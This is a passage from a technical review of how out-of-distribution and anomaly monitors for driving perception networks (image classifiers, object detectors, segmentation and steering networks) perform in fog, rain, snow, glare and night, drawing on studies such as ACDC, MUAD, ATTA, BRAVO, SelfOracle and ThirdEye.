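| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
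| Most similar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

All three networks improved at every step, so the monitor's ranking is related to their errors, even though the monitor had no access to the networks. The effect is modest, however. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised ResNet-50's score by less than 6 points, still far below the 75% to 80% that models of this type typically reach on Cityscapes. If the measure behaved like a simple average over images, ResNet-50 would score about 40% on the least similar quarter and 49% on the most similar quarter.

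The experiment also avoided choosing a threshold. In the earlier version of the paper, Keser and colleagues report that the same monitor flagged every Indian image at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones, so it would have raised an alarm even on the quarter that the networks handled best. Ranking images within a new country is useful for choosing which ones to label and add to the training data, but a car that needs a yes or no for each frame would get an alarm on every one.

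The Indian images mainly test a change of location, so these gains are not evidence about fog or snow. ACDC's images have object and pixel labels, so a similar test in bad weather would be straightforward. Researchers could measure a network's errors on each ACDC image and check whether the images with the most errors also get the highest monitor scores.

### Slush and glare on Swedish roads

Every detector tested in *Uncertainty-Aware Weather-Related Road Surface Condition Classification* (Bergman and Kulaglic, 2026) failed on real glare and slush. Bergman and Kulaglic worked with Klimator, a Swedish company that detects and forecasts road conditions. Its cars carry a camera and lasers that measure the road surface. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier to tell dry, wet and snowy roads apart, using the laser readings as labels. Training only the last layer of the pre-trained network gave 73.9%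 accuracy.

Images taken seconds apart on the same road are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. The researchers skipped 40 metres of driving after each image they kept and assigned images from the same hour to a single subset.

The detectors were tested on three kinds of unfamiliar road images, showing cars, slush or strong glare, and on pictures unrelated to roads, including CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. ViM did best on the car images, with an AUROC of 76%, but still missed 79% of them. For glare, slush and CIFAR-10, the table lists AUROC, then the share of images missed when the threshold accepted 95% of normal images.

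| Detector | Glare | Slush | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 58% / 91% | 68% / 86% | 68% / 83% |
| Energy | 62% / 93% | 64% / 87% | 59% / 94% |
| ReAct | 65% / 90% | 67% / 86% | 83% / 84% |
| ViM | 58% / 93% | 59% / 94% | 99.8% / 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48% / 94% | 51% / 96% | 99.9% / 0.1% |

The nearest-neighbour detector flagged almost every CIFAR-10 image as out-of-distribution, but only 6% of glare images and 4% of slush images, compared with 5% of ordinary images. Choosing a detector by its results on unrelated images would have meant picking one that can't tell slush or glare from a normal road.

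Slush is a semantic shift. The classifier has only three classes and none of them is slush, so any answer it gives is strictly wrong and the detector should flag the image. Glare is a covariate shift, because a dry road in glare is still dry. Whether the detector should flag it depends on whether the classifier still recognises the surface, which can't be determined from the detector scores alone.

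Bergman and Kulaglic themselves doubt that these images should count as out of distribution. Klimator's cars took them on the same drives as the training images, and the class definitions make overlap likely. An image counted as slush if at least 40% of its laser readings were slush and at most 10% were dry, wet or snow. An image counted as snow if at least 80% of its readings were snow, so up to 20% could be something else. Roads also change gradually from snow to slush to water, so even a person would find some images near the boundary hard to classify.

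That argument is a weaker defence of the detectors for glare, and it doesn't help the user. The classifier gets roughly 26 of every 100 ordinary images wrong. A threshold that flags 5% of those images can catch at most 5 of these mistakes, so at least 21 would get through even with a perfect ranking. As a better test, the thesis proposes that future work run the detectors on the road and check whether the classifier also gets the flagged images wrong.

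Showing the classifier unrelated pictures during training, a method called outlier exposure, didn't improve glare detection either. Bergman and Kulaglic tried it with CIFAR-10 and with a set of texture images. AUROC on glare fell from 58% to 52% with CIFAR-10 and to 43% with the texture images. Training with CIFAR-10 did raise accuracy on ordinary roads to 80.2%, whereas other researchers found losses on shifted images. Bergman and Kulaglic trained these versions for only 20 epochs, so longer training might change the result.

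Glare seems harder for a monitor to detect in the thesis than in the work on Cityscapes, where Grounding DINO with a flow missed only 5% of the images with synthetic flare. The normal data may explain much of the difference. Cityscapes shows streets in fair weather, so almost any disturbance stands out. Klimator's normal images already include dry, wet and snowy roads, with reflections from the wet surfaces, so a monitor that accepts them is less likely to flag a bright patch. The same should happen when a carmaker adds bad weather to the training data to make its perception model more robust.

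### What object detectors lose in the same weather

Some of the best recent evidence on losses in real weather also uses ACDC. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving collection, and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. Three were versions of YOLO, which finds all objects in a single pass. The others were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer.

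They measured mean average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people. This score rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

All five detectors did worse in bad weather, and the largest loss was 62.9%, at night. DETR was the least robust overall, with an average precision on ACDC about 31% lower than in clear weather. If both losses refer to all four classes together and the average gives each condition equal weight, the detector that lost 62.9% at night lost no more than about 21% on average across fog, rain and snow. Night would then be by far the most harmful condition for it.

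The losses are uncertain for two reasons. Mahin and colleagues compared Swiss roads in bad weather with American roads in clear weather, so part of each loss may come from the change of country and camera. The score also gives each of the four classes equal weight, however few objects the class contains. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, so a few missed trucks can lower the average as much as hundreds of missed cars. Buses were the most sensitive class, but the fog images contain only 23 of them.

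Mahin and colleagues also tested whether the detectors' confidence could serve as a warning. They grouped the predicted boxes by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct. The YOLO models had the smallest gap, which is encouraging for a monitor that relies on confidence. But the test covers only the boxes that a detector draws. A pedestrian the detector misses in the dark has no box and no confidence value, so a detector can score well on this measure while making the most dangerous errors.

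### When detectors first fail in synthetic weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* compares whole conditions, so it can't show how bad the weather has to get before a detector fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) looked for that point in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They took 100 clear images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and added synthetic weather or lighting in steps of 2.5% of its maximum strength. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the object detector's predicted class changed or its box moved too far. They averaged this first failure point over all the images.

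On average, YOLOv11s first failed at 15% strength for snow, 20% for shadow, 25% for added brightness, 40% for rain, 53% for sun flare, 61% for fog and 91% for darkness. Averaged over the seven conditions, Faster R-CNN first failed at 72% strength, the highest of any model tested, and the two YOLO models at about 43%.

Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the models can work effectively at night, since Faster R-CNN's average failure point for darkness was 98.8%. But on ACDC's images of real roads, night caused the largest loss. Their synthetic test darkens daytime photographs, which keeps the daylight shadows and most of the detail, while a real camera at night also records noise, headlights, reflections and deep shadows between street lamps. An engineer relying on the synthetic test would consider an alarm at night unnecessary, but the ACDC results suggest that it is often justified.

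Two other weaknesses of the method matter for setting an alarm. It compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image rather than with the truth, so a detector that is wrong from the start can appear robust. It also considers only the object the detector recognises best. In a street with several cars, a small change in brightness may change which car that is, which would count as a failure even though the detector still finds both cars. This could explain why the YOLO models failed early under added brightness and shadow while their average confidence hardly changed.

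Average failure points are also a poor guide to safe limits. Pettersen and Zhu suggest treating 70% fog strength, the average failure point for Faster R-CNN, as the point beyond which relying on that model becomes dangerous. But it will fail on many images earlier. For Detectron2, another of their models, the failure points in fog had a standard deviation of 25 points. If a model's failure points followed a bell curve with that spread and an average of 70%, it would fail on 5% of images by about 29% fog strength. An alarm meant to catch nearly all failures would have to sound at about that strength, when the model still works on most images. Pettersen and Zhu also point out that nobody has matched their strength scale to visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres.

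The models' average confidence declined gradually as fog thickened, which suggests a monitor would have time to react. But in darkness, confidence stayed high until about 90% to 95% strength and then fell to zero. In rain and snow, it dropped suddenly for all the models at once, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software that draws the weather. With snow, confidence fell sharply at the weakest setting and then partly recovered. A monitor tuned on these images could learn to respond to the software's artefacts.

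### Whether the alarms were warranted

ACDC's night images allow the most direct comparison. Grounding DINO with a flow flagged 98% of them, and object detectors trained on clear daytime images lost up to 62.9% of their average precision on the same kind of image. Alarms are reasonable for those detectors. Still, a monitor that flags almost every night image gives the car little more information than a light sensor would, and it doesn't identify the frames in which the detector missed a person.

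The same monitor's results on rain are harder to judge. It raised no alarm on 35% of the rainy images, which may be the ones with light rain that object detectors handle well, or may include wet roads whose reflections cause errors. The published figures fit both possibilities because the two studies measured alarms and errors separately.

Object detectors, like the classifiers discussed earlier, differ in which images should trigger an alarm. In tests by Pettersen and Zhu, the output of Faster R-CNN never changed under added brightness, even at full strength, while that of YOLOv11s changed at an average strength of 25%. A monitor that doesn't use the perception model would raise the same alarms for both.

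Training also changes the point at which a detector fails. Pettersen and Zhu tested object detectors that a university racing team had trained to find the cones beside a track. After the team added synthetic weather to the training images, the average failure point under sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5% for the best version. Under snow, it fell from 72.4% to at most 69.7%. A flare alarm that suited the original detector would sound far too early for the retrained one, while a snow alarm might need to sound slightly sooner.

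## Finding unknown objects on the road in bad weather

A monitor that scores whole images can detect fog and still miss a mattress in the lane. Pixel-level detectors are designed to find such objects. They use a segmentation network to score how badly each pixel fits all of the network's known classes (19 for Cityscapes).

### From pixel scores to suspected objects

The simplest detectors score each pixel separately, using measures such as its top softmax probability or energy. Others need extra training. PEBAL (2022) applies outlier exposure to parts of an image by pasting cut-out objects from unrelated photographs into street scenes and training the network to give the pasted pixels high energy.

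To turn the scores into a map of suspected objects, the system marks every pixel above a threshold and groups neighbouring marked pixels together. Small errors matter a great deal at this step because an obstacle can cover so little of the image. A road image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, and an obstacle 60 pixels wide and 40 high covers only 2,400. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other pixels marks about 21,000, nearly nine times the area of the obstacle. The grouping step can discard most of these pixels if they are scattered across the image, but if they form one patch on the road ahead, the map shows a large obstacle that isn't there.

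Fog can raise the scores of ordinary road and sky, which causes false alarms. It can also hide the obstacle. In the fog model used earlier, an object 100 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast at a density of 0.005 per metre but only 14% at 0.02. At the higher density, its pixels look much like the surrounding haze, and their scores may fall below the threshold.

The usual summary number doesn't distinguish these two failures. FPR95 is, in this field, the share of known-class pixels that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the pixels on unknown objects. Researchers find that threshold afterwards, on the test images themselves. Suppose that in clear weather known pixels score 0 on average and obstacle pixels 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Fog might raise the known pixels' scores by 1 or lower the obstacle's by 1:

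| Condition | FPR95 | Known pixels flagged at the clear-weather threshold | Obstacle pixels missed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Road and sky score higher | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5% |
| Obstacle scores lower | 8.8% | 0.9% | 26% |

Both kinds of fog give the same FPR95, but with a fixed threshold, a car in one would brake when there is no obstacle, and a car in the other would fail to detect part of a real one.

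Studies also report average precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over thresholds. It depends on how much of the image those objects cover, so it is a poor way to compare results across test sets.

### Rendered weather in MUAD

*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 10,413 street scenes rendered with software that simulates falling raindrops and snowflakes, the scattering of light in fog, and the camera sensor. The 3,420 training images show normal weather and leave out nine classes: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags. Objects from these classes appear in the test images as unknown objects, in normal weather and in two strengths of fog, rain or snow. The researchers chose the strengths by eye because no standard scale exists for bad weather on the road.

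The study trained two segmentation networks, the convolutional DeepLabv3+ and the transformer-based SegFormer, and scored pixels with the top softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Detector | Normal weather | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, softmax | 86% / 39% | 63% / 67% | 60% / 75% |
| DeepLabv3+, dropout | 84% / 46% | 75% / 58% | 69% / 68% |
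| DeepLabv3+, ensemble | 87% / 38% | 65% / 64% | 61% / 72% |
| SegFormer, softmax | 86% / 41% | 74% / 59% | 66% / 70% |
| SegFormer, dropout | 88% / 34% | 77% / 55% | 70% / 66% |
| SegFormer, ensemble | 88% / 33% | 69% / 63% | 59% / 73% |

None of these detectors was good even in normal weather, where catching 95% of the unknown pixels meant flagging at least a third of the known ones. In medium weather, their AUROC fell by 9 to 23 points. The SegFormer ensemble was narrowly the best detector in normal weather but had the lowest AUROC in severe weather, while dropout degraded the least for both networks.

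Some of the alarms were probably justified. On the same images, plain DeepLabv3+'s mean intersection over union on known classes fell from 57% in normal weather to 32% and then 19%, so the network was mislabelling much of the scene. FPR95 counts an alarm on a road pixel as false even if the network has labelled that pixel a building. MUAD has the labels needed to separate these alarms from those on correctly labelled pixels, but the published scores combine them. The scores also combine fog, rain and snow, and every test subset is one-third night images, so the table can't show which condition degraded detection the most.

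### Synthetic fog and what ATTA recovered

Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, altered an existing test, Fishyscapes Static, instead of rendering a new one. The test consists of Cityscapes photographs with unfamiliar objects blended in. They applied fog, a colour change and blur, each with a 50% probability, to its 30 public images, so roughly one image in eight stayed clean. They then added their own adaptation method, also called ATTA. The table again gives AUROC and FPR95. Meta-OOD is a detector trained to be unsure about unrelated photographs.

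| Detector | Original images | Altered images | Altered images with ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 92% / 24% | 71% / 100% | 93% / 23% |
| Softmax entropy | 93% / 23% | 71% / 100% | 94% / 20% |
| Max-logit | 96% / 18% | 74% / 90% | 95% / 24% |
| Energy | 96% / 18% | 74% / 90% | 95% / 19% |
| Meta-OOD | 98% / 14% | 78% / 100% | 98% / 11% |
| PEBAL | 99.6% / 1.5% | 68% / 97% | 99.2% / 2.9% |

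PEBAL was the best detector on the original images and had the lowest AUROC on the altered ones. Fog caused nearly all of the decline. PEBAL's FPR95 was 2.1% with blur alone, 6.3% with the colour change alone and 92% with fog alone. Its AUROC with fog alone was 48%, which means that the pasted objects no longer stood out from the road, buildings and sky.

Gao and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to higher scores on known-class pixels, which cause false alarms. The segmentation network's errors don't justify these alarms. Its accuracy on known classes fell from 97.6% to 72.3% on the altered images, but if accuracy is measured per pixel, flagging 97% of all known pixels means flagging at least 96% of those the network labelled correctly.

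ATTA adjusts the network to each image before scoring it. Many segmentation networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation recorded during training. In fog the recorded values no longer fit. ATTA compares them with the values in the new image, converts the difference into a probability p that the image comes from unfamiliar conditions, and uses

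mean = p × (mean in this image) + (1 − p) × (mean in training)

with the same mixture for the variance. Next, it fits two bell curves to the image's pixel scores, treats pixels that clearly belong to the higher curve as unknown and those that clearly belong to the lower one as known, and takes one training step to make the network more certain of both. It resets the network before the next image.

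The mixing protects performance in good weather. A simpler method that always uses the image's own statistics also worked well on the altered images, giving PEBAL an FPR95 of 4.3%. But on Lost and Found, where conditions closely match Cityscapes, the simpler method raised PEBAL's FPR95 from 4.8% to 29%, while ATTA kept it at 4.5%.

The near-complete recovery on the altered images is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose ATTA's settings on those images. They also used the fog effect from ImageNet-C, which covers near and distant objects alike, so correcting the statistics of the whole image suits it better than real fog. On Road Anomaly, 60 internet photographs of real obstacles in varied conditions, ATTA lowered PEBAL's FPR95 only from 45% to 34%. When the researchers let the adjustments accumulate from one image to the next, FPR95 was 51% or 68%, depending on the order of the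 images. Accumulation might work better on consecutive frames from one drive, because they resemble each other more than these photographs do.

Object-level scores from another benchmark, RoadObstacle21, roughly separate false alarms from misses. Its images vary in road surface, lighting and weather. The first score measures how much of each suspected object really is an obstacle, so false alarms lower it. ATTA raised PEBAL's score from 8% to 38%. The second measures how well the detections overlap the real obstacles, so misses and poor outlines lower it. ATTA raised this score from 30% to 44%. ATTA helped far more with false alarms than with misses, but most of a typical suspected object was still not an obstacle.

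Adapting to each image with ATTA also increased processing time on an older graphics card from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds per image.

### Real obstacles in computer-generated fog

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) added fog of three densities to the Lost and Found photographs, making the haze thicker with distance, and kept the original obstacle labels. One detector held up well in these tests.

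One study compared U3HS, a convolutional network, with Prior2Former (P2F), which uses a transformer. Neither needs examples of unknown objects in training. For each pixel, both represent the evidence for each of the K known classes as a positive number κ, and compute the uncertainty as K divided by the sum of the κ's. With 19 classes, the uncertainty is 0.1 if the κ's sum to 190 and 1 if they sum to 19. U3HS then groups uncertain pixels with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours and drops isolated ones.

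The table gives average precision and FPR95 for both detectors. The last column gives the AUROC of a whole-image detector that uses features from U3HS to detect the fog itself.

| Fog density per metre | U3HS | P2F | Whole-image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 55.8% / 26.1% | 66.6% / 16.8% | |
| 0.005 | 51.7% / 45.4% | 67.6% / 16.0% | 60.5% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% / 43.8% | 68.2% / 15.3% | 70.3% |
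| 0.02 | 50.1% / 40.8% | 69.6% / 17.6% | 88.2% |

Nearly all of U3HS's loss in performance came with the lightest fog, and its FPR95 improved slightly as the fog thickened, although Schmidt and colleagues describe its results as correlated with fog density. In the lightest fog, false alarms had nearly doubled and the whole-image detector was little better than guessing, so a car that relied on that detector to decide when to distrust U3HS would get no useful warning. In dense fog the warning became fairly reliable.

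P2F's FPR95 stayed between 15% and 18% throughout. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two networks differ in design and P2F is also much better at labelling known classes. P2F's labelling of known classes did get worse in fog. On Cityscapes images with the same three fog densities, its mean intersection over union fell from 75.8% to 73.6% and then 68.5%.

The test may also be easier than one that scores the full road scene. Lost and Found labels the drivable road and the obstacles on it in detail, but not the sky or buildings. If only the labeled areas are scored, a detector could flag the whole foggy sky without penalty.

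### Training for weather and unknown objects together

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares two authors with ATTA, tried to prepare the network during training. It first tested what happens when a network learns either to cope with weather or to find unknown objects, but not both. It used 240 difficult images from MUAD, along with ACDC-POC, which has 200 of ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night with unknown objects painted in by an image generator.

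The table gives FPR95 for unknown objects, then mean intersection over union for known classes. All the networks in it are versions of DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes.

| Training | ACDC-POC | MUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5% / 46.9% | 72.8% / 29.5% |
| Weather: altered colours, blur, contrast | 72.8% / 48.6% | 81.1% / 29.4% |
| Weather: RobustNet | 62.7% / 47.4% | 58.6% / 32.2% |
| Unknown objects: PEBAL | 14.4% / 45.6% | 47.6% / 29.1% |
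| Unknown objects: RPL | 1.2% / 46.4% | 24.5% / 29.9% |
| Both: *Generalize or Detect?* | 1.0% / 54.1% | 18.7% / 31.3% |

On ACDC-POC, training for weather made the network a little better at labelling the known scene and worse at finding unknown objects. A network that learns to ignore changes in appearance can also become too confident about strange objects, and a detector that relies on its confidence then misses them. Training with unknown objects had the opposite side effect of making the network less confident about familiar things that looked different, such as a car in an unusual colour. It also lowered accuracy on known classes by about a point or less, a much milder trade-off than Zhang and colleagues found for outlier exposure on small images.

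The combined method generates new training images by pasting the outline of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes scene. An image generator then draws the whole scene in a specified city, weather and time of day. The training loss compares scores instead of setting target values. It penalises the network when an unknown object doesn't score well above known pixels, or when a known pixel in the redrawn scene scores higher than its counterpart in the original.

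Adding the generated images to the training of Mask2Anomaly, another detector, raised average precision on Road Anomaly from 80% to 85% but worsened FPR95 from 13% to 22%. FPR95 fell to 7.5% only with the new loss and training procedure. The image descriptions also included rain, snow, fog and night, so the method was trained on imitations of the conditions in ACDC. Its results don't show how it would handle conditions missing from the descriptions.

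The low FPR95 values on ACDC-POC suggest that detectors can still work in real bad weather, though the painted objects may be unusually easy to find. In fog, RPL flagged 0.6% of known pixels when it caught 95% of the object pixels. PEBAL flagged 14% over all four conditions, compared with 92% in ATTA's synthetic fog. *Generalize or Detect?* warns that painting an object into part of an image can leave inconsistencies with the background, and a detector might respond to those. On Road Anomaly's photographs of real obstacles, RPL's FPR95 was 18%. The study also had no clear-weather version of the painted test, so it doesn't show how much the weather degraded detection.

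Segmenting known classes at night was a bigger problem than detecting unknown objects in fog. RPL's mean intersection over union for known classes was 71% in ACDC's fog images but 24% at night, and the combined method raised the night score only to 35%.

### Unknown objects and real weather in the BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 100 submissions tested on six sets of images. These include real photographs of unusual obstacles, Cityscapes scenes with lens drops, flare or objects added synthetically, and ACDC, which has driving scenes in snow. The organisers scored the detection of unknown objects only on the real obstacles and the added objects. On ACDC they scored how well a model labelled known classes and whether its confidence dropped where it was wrong. The results therefore show whether the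 models that find unknown objects are also reliable in snow, but not whether they can find unknown objects in snow.

Submissions that did well on known classes often didn't do well on unknown objects. The combined scores for the two had a correlation of −0.05 across submissions. Scores on real obstacles had a correlation of −0.03 with scores in ACDC's fog, 0.03 with snow and 0.37 with night. Scores in different kinds of weather were much more strongly correlated, such as 0.97 between rain and snow.

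The winning team's experiments give a concrete case. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, attached a simple segmentation layer to DINOv2 and retrained the whole network on Cityscapes. They also tried Mask2Former, a more elaborate output stage that predicts whole regions, on the largest DINOv2 network:

| Output stage | Known pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unknown-object pixels | Wrong labels accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones |
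|---|---|---|
| Simple layer | 15.3% | 37.6% |
| Mask2Former | 4.5% | 63.6% |

Mask2Former gave far fewer false alarms when looking for unknown objects and labelled known classes slightly more accurately, but it missed many more of its own mistakes on known classes. The right-hand column averages over ACDC and the synthetic sets. The pattern is the same on ACDC alone, where the overall score was 67.7 with the simple layer and 49.1 with Mask2Former.

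DINOv2 features worked poorly when Keser and colleagues modelled them with a flow to monitor whole images, but they worked well with the simple layer after the network was retrained for segmentation. Even the smallest DINOv2 network wrongly flagged only 20% of known pixels while catching 95% of the unknown ones, compared with 39% for a network of the same size pre-trained on ImageNet.

More driving data didn't clearly help. In a second track, teams could train on several road datasets, including BDD100K, which has images taken in bad weather. The best entry scored 62.6 overall, compared with 77.9 for the winner trained only on Cityscapes. The teams used different networks, so this gap doesn't prove that the extra images were useless, but Vu and colleagues report that the two approaches entered in both tracks didn't gain notably from them.

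## Monitors tested in driving simulators

Tests on road photographs can show that a network mislabelled a snowy street, but not whether a car relying on that network would have left the road. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated car, so each steering command changes the next image. Researchers can then check whether a crash or lane departure followed each alarm.

### What the loop adds

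Steering networks need simulator tests because a single steering angle is rarely right or wrong. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody usually knows the best angle for a new scene, and that even when the error is known, it is unclear whether it matters. They therefore judge how the car drives, and count a failure when it hits something or leaves the road.

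A small error that persists can do more harm than a large one that is brief. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If fog makes the network hold a heading 2° off the direction of the lane, the car drifts 0.47 metres sideways every second and is 1.4 metres off course after three seconds. A heading error of 10° that lasts a tenth of a second moves the car only 0.23 metres, which the network can correct, but a frame-by-frame test would rate this error as far worse.

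Most of the evidence comes from the Udacity simulator, which an online education company built to teach people to program self-driving cars. A network trained on recordings of human driving steers the car around a closed track at 30 miles per hour. The simulator records a failure when the car touches anything other than the road, then puts it back on the track.

The Udacity studies scored images from recorded laps, so no alarm slowed the car or handed control to anyone. A "caught" failure in these studies is one that a driver or backup system would have had a chance to prevent. In the CARLA braking test by Guerin and colleagues, an alarm did stop the car.

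### SelfOracle and its sunny-day threshold

Stocco and Calzana built SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor that Grewal and colleagues later used for comparison. The monitor averages the reconstruction error over several frames so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana assume that the reconstruction error at each pixel follows a bell curve around zero, with a spread that varies from pixel to pixel. The sum of the squared errors then roughly follows a gamma distribution, whose density at a score e is proportional to

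e^(α−1) · exp(−βe)

The alarm threshold comes from a gamma distribution, with shape α and rate β, fitted to the scores from sunny driving. It is set so that a chosen share of the distribution lies above it. In the paper's example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average sunny score is 15/392, or 0.038. About 95% of sunny scores should fall below a threshold of about 0.056, and about 99% below one of about 0.065.

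The tests covered the monitor with three steering networks (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) on three tracks. Each network drove two laps per track in each of eight conditions: sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The weather strengthened and weakened in a 60-second loop, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles per second, so the car met a wide range of severity in a single lap.

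The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A monitor should raise an alarm in a window if a failure follows after a further 50 frames, so a correct alarm comes roughly four to eight seconds before the failure. They left out the frames just after each failure and counted most other windows as safe, including those in bad weather, so an alarm in any of these is a false alarm. Their study therefore measures how often the monitor raises an alarm in bad weather when no failure is near, which later Udacity studies apparently don't measure.

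These are the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions, over all three networks:

| Share of sunny scores allowed above the threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

With the gamma distribution, false alarms stayed at or below the target in sunshine. In bad weather they were more than twice as frequent at the looser threshold and over twenty times as frequent at the stricter one. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% figure with a 1% false-alarm rate in sunshine, but the results table gives 4.6% at that threshold.

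A high AUROC didn't guarantee a useful threshold. Another version of SelfOracle, which used a recurrent network to predict each frame from the preceding ones, had an AUROC of 91.5%, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 92.4%. At the 5% setting, it raised no false alarms in sunshine but caught only 10% of the failures. Its scores ranked the windows well, but the threshold fitted to sunny driving was too high.

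### How long the alarm stayed on

The 11.9% figure understates how much of the time the monitor was in alarm. Stocco and Calzana assume that the first alarm triggers a handover, so they do not count later windows in the same run of false alarms.

The number of windows left out can be estimated from the paper's table. One autoencoder raised no alarms at the stricter threshold, so its 16,242 safe windows in bad weather should be the full set. The variational autoencoder's results at the looser threshold cover only 8,649 of these, including 1,027 false alarms. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeats of an earlier false alarm, as the paper's exclusion rule implies, the variational autoencoder was in alarm in 8,620 of the 16,242 safe windows, or 53%. The same calculation gives 31% at the stricter threshold.

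In bad weather, the monitor raised an alarm in 77% of the windows that led to a failure and about 53% of those counted as safe. At the stricter threshold, the rates were 56% and 31%. Given these results, its AUROC on the full set of bad-weather windows can't be above about 81%, so the published 92.4% presumably leaves out the repeats.

Some of the false alarms were early warnings. A window ten seconds before a crash in thickening snow counts as safe, although an alarm then would be useful to a driver. Early warnings may also explain why SelfOracle's results barely got worse when the researchers asked for warnings up to six seconds ahead. The researchers suspect this is partly because their tracks contain unusual conditions almost throughout.

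The value of an alarm depended on which of the three networks was driving. Chauffeur, which steers from the last 100 frames instead of one, produced 121 windows that led to a failure, compared with 196 for DAVE-2. By the same estimate, SelfOracle was in alarm in about 55% of Chauffeur's safe windows and 54% of DAVE-2's. Because Chauffeur failed less often, only 20% of its counted alarms were correct, compared with 33% for DAVE-2.

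Stocco and Calzana combine the results for all weather conditions. So their study can't show whether fog lowered the reconstruction error, as it did in the CIFAR-10-C tests by Viviers and colleagues, or whether SelfOracle did better in rain than in snow.

### ThirdEye and the F3 score

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses the steering network itself to compute an attention map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the predicted steering angle. These values can differ sharply between similar images, so ThirdEye averages the maps of 20 noisy copies of each frame. On a sunny road, the attention forms two clusters, one along each edge of the lane. In an example from shortly before a failure, much of the attention had moved to the background.

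The researchers tried three ways to turn a map into a score. One averages the map's intensity, and another applies an autoencoder trained on maps from sunny driving. The third averages the change in each pixel's attention from one frame to the next:

score = average over all pixels of (h now − h one frame earlier)

As written, this formula measures only the change in average intensity, because positive and negative changes cancel out. If attention moved from a lane marking to a tree but the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The software may use absolute values, since the paper describes all the scores as strictly positive.

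The test used 51 laps in bad weather, all driven by DAVE-2. The "extreme" set has 21 laps from the SelfOracle study. The "moderate" set has 30 new laps with rain, fog or snow at ten strengths from 10% to 100%, but with the ordinary sunny sky. The names are slightly misleading, because some moderate laps have rain at full strength, and extreme laps probably include some light rain, since the weather in the SelfOracle study varied in strength during a lap. The clearest difference between the two sets is the brightness of the scene.

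The main measure is the F3 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of failures caught):

F3 = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

In a later test on the extreme laps, SelfOracle had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.95, which gives an F3 of 0.92, usually written as 92. F3 gives recall much more weight than precision because a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. A monitor can therefore score well despite raising too many alarms. If one window in five precedes a failure, a monitor that is always in alarm has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F3 of 71.

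Stocco and colleagues found that ThirdEye, using the frame-to-frame score, had the same F3 of 80 in extreme and moderate weather. It caught 100% of failures in extreme weather and 96% in moderate weather, but only 30% and 34% of its alarms, respectively, were correct.

Its reported lead over SelfOracle in extreme weather was probably much too large. The paper reports an F3 of 33 for SelfOracle and an improvement of 142% over it. But the precision of 23% and recall of 87% listed beside SelfOracle's F3 give a score of about 68, which would reduce the improvement to about 18%.

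### Ensembles and dropout on the same laps

Grewal and colleagues retested SelfOracle and ThirdEye on these laps and compared them with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which both raise an alarm when several steering predictions disagree.

The researchers trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 sunny images and combined them into ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. For dropout, they tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of repetitions. They kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without failing. They then took the highest score in each window and checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure.

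The table gives precision, recall and F3, averaged over the three lead times:

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 91 / 89 / 89 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 96 / 92 / 93 |
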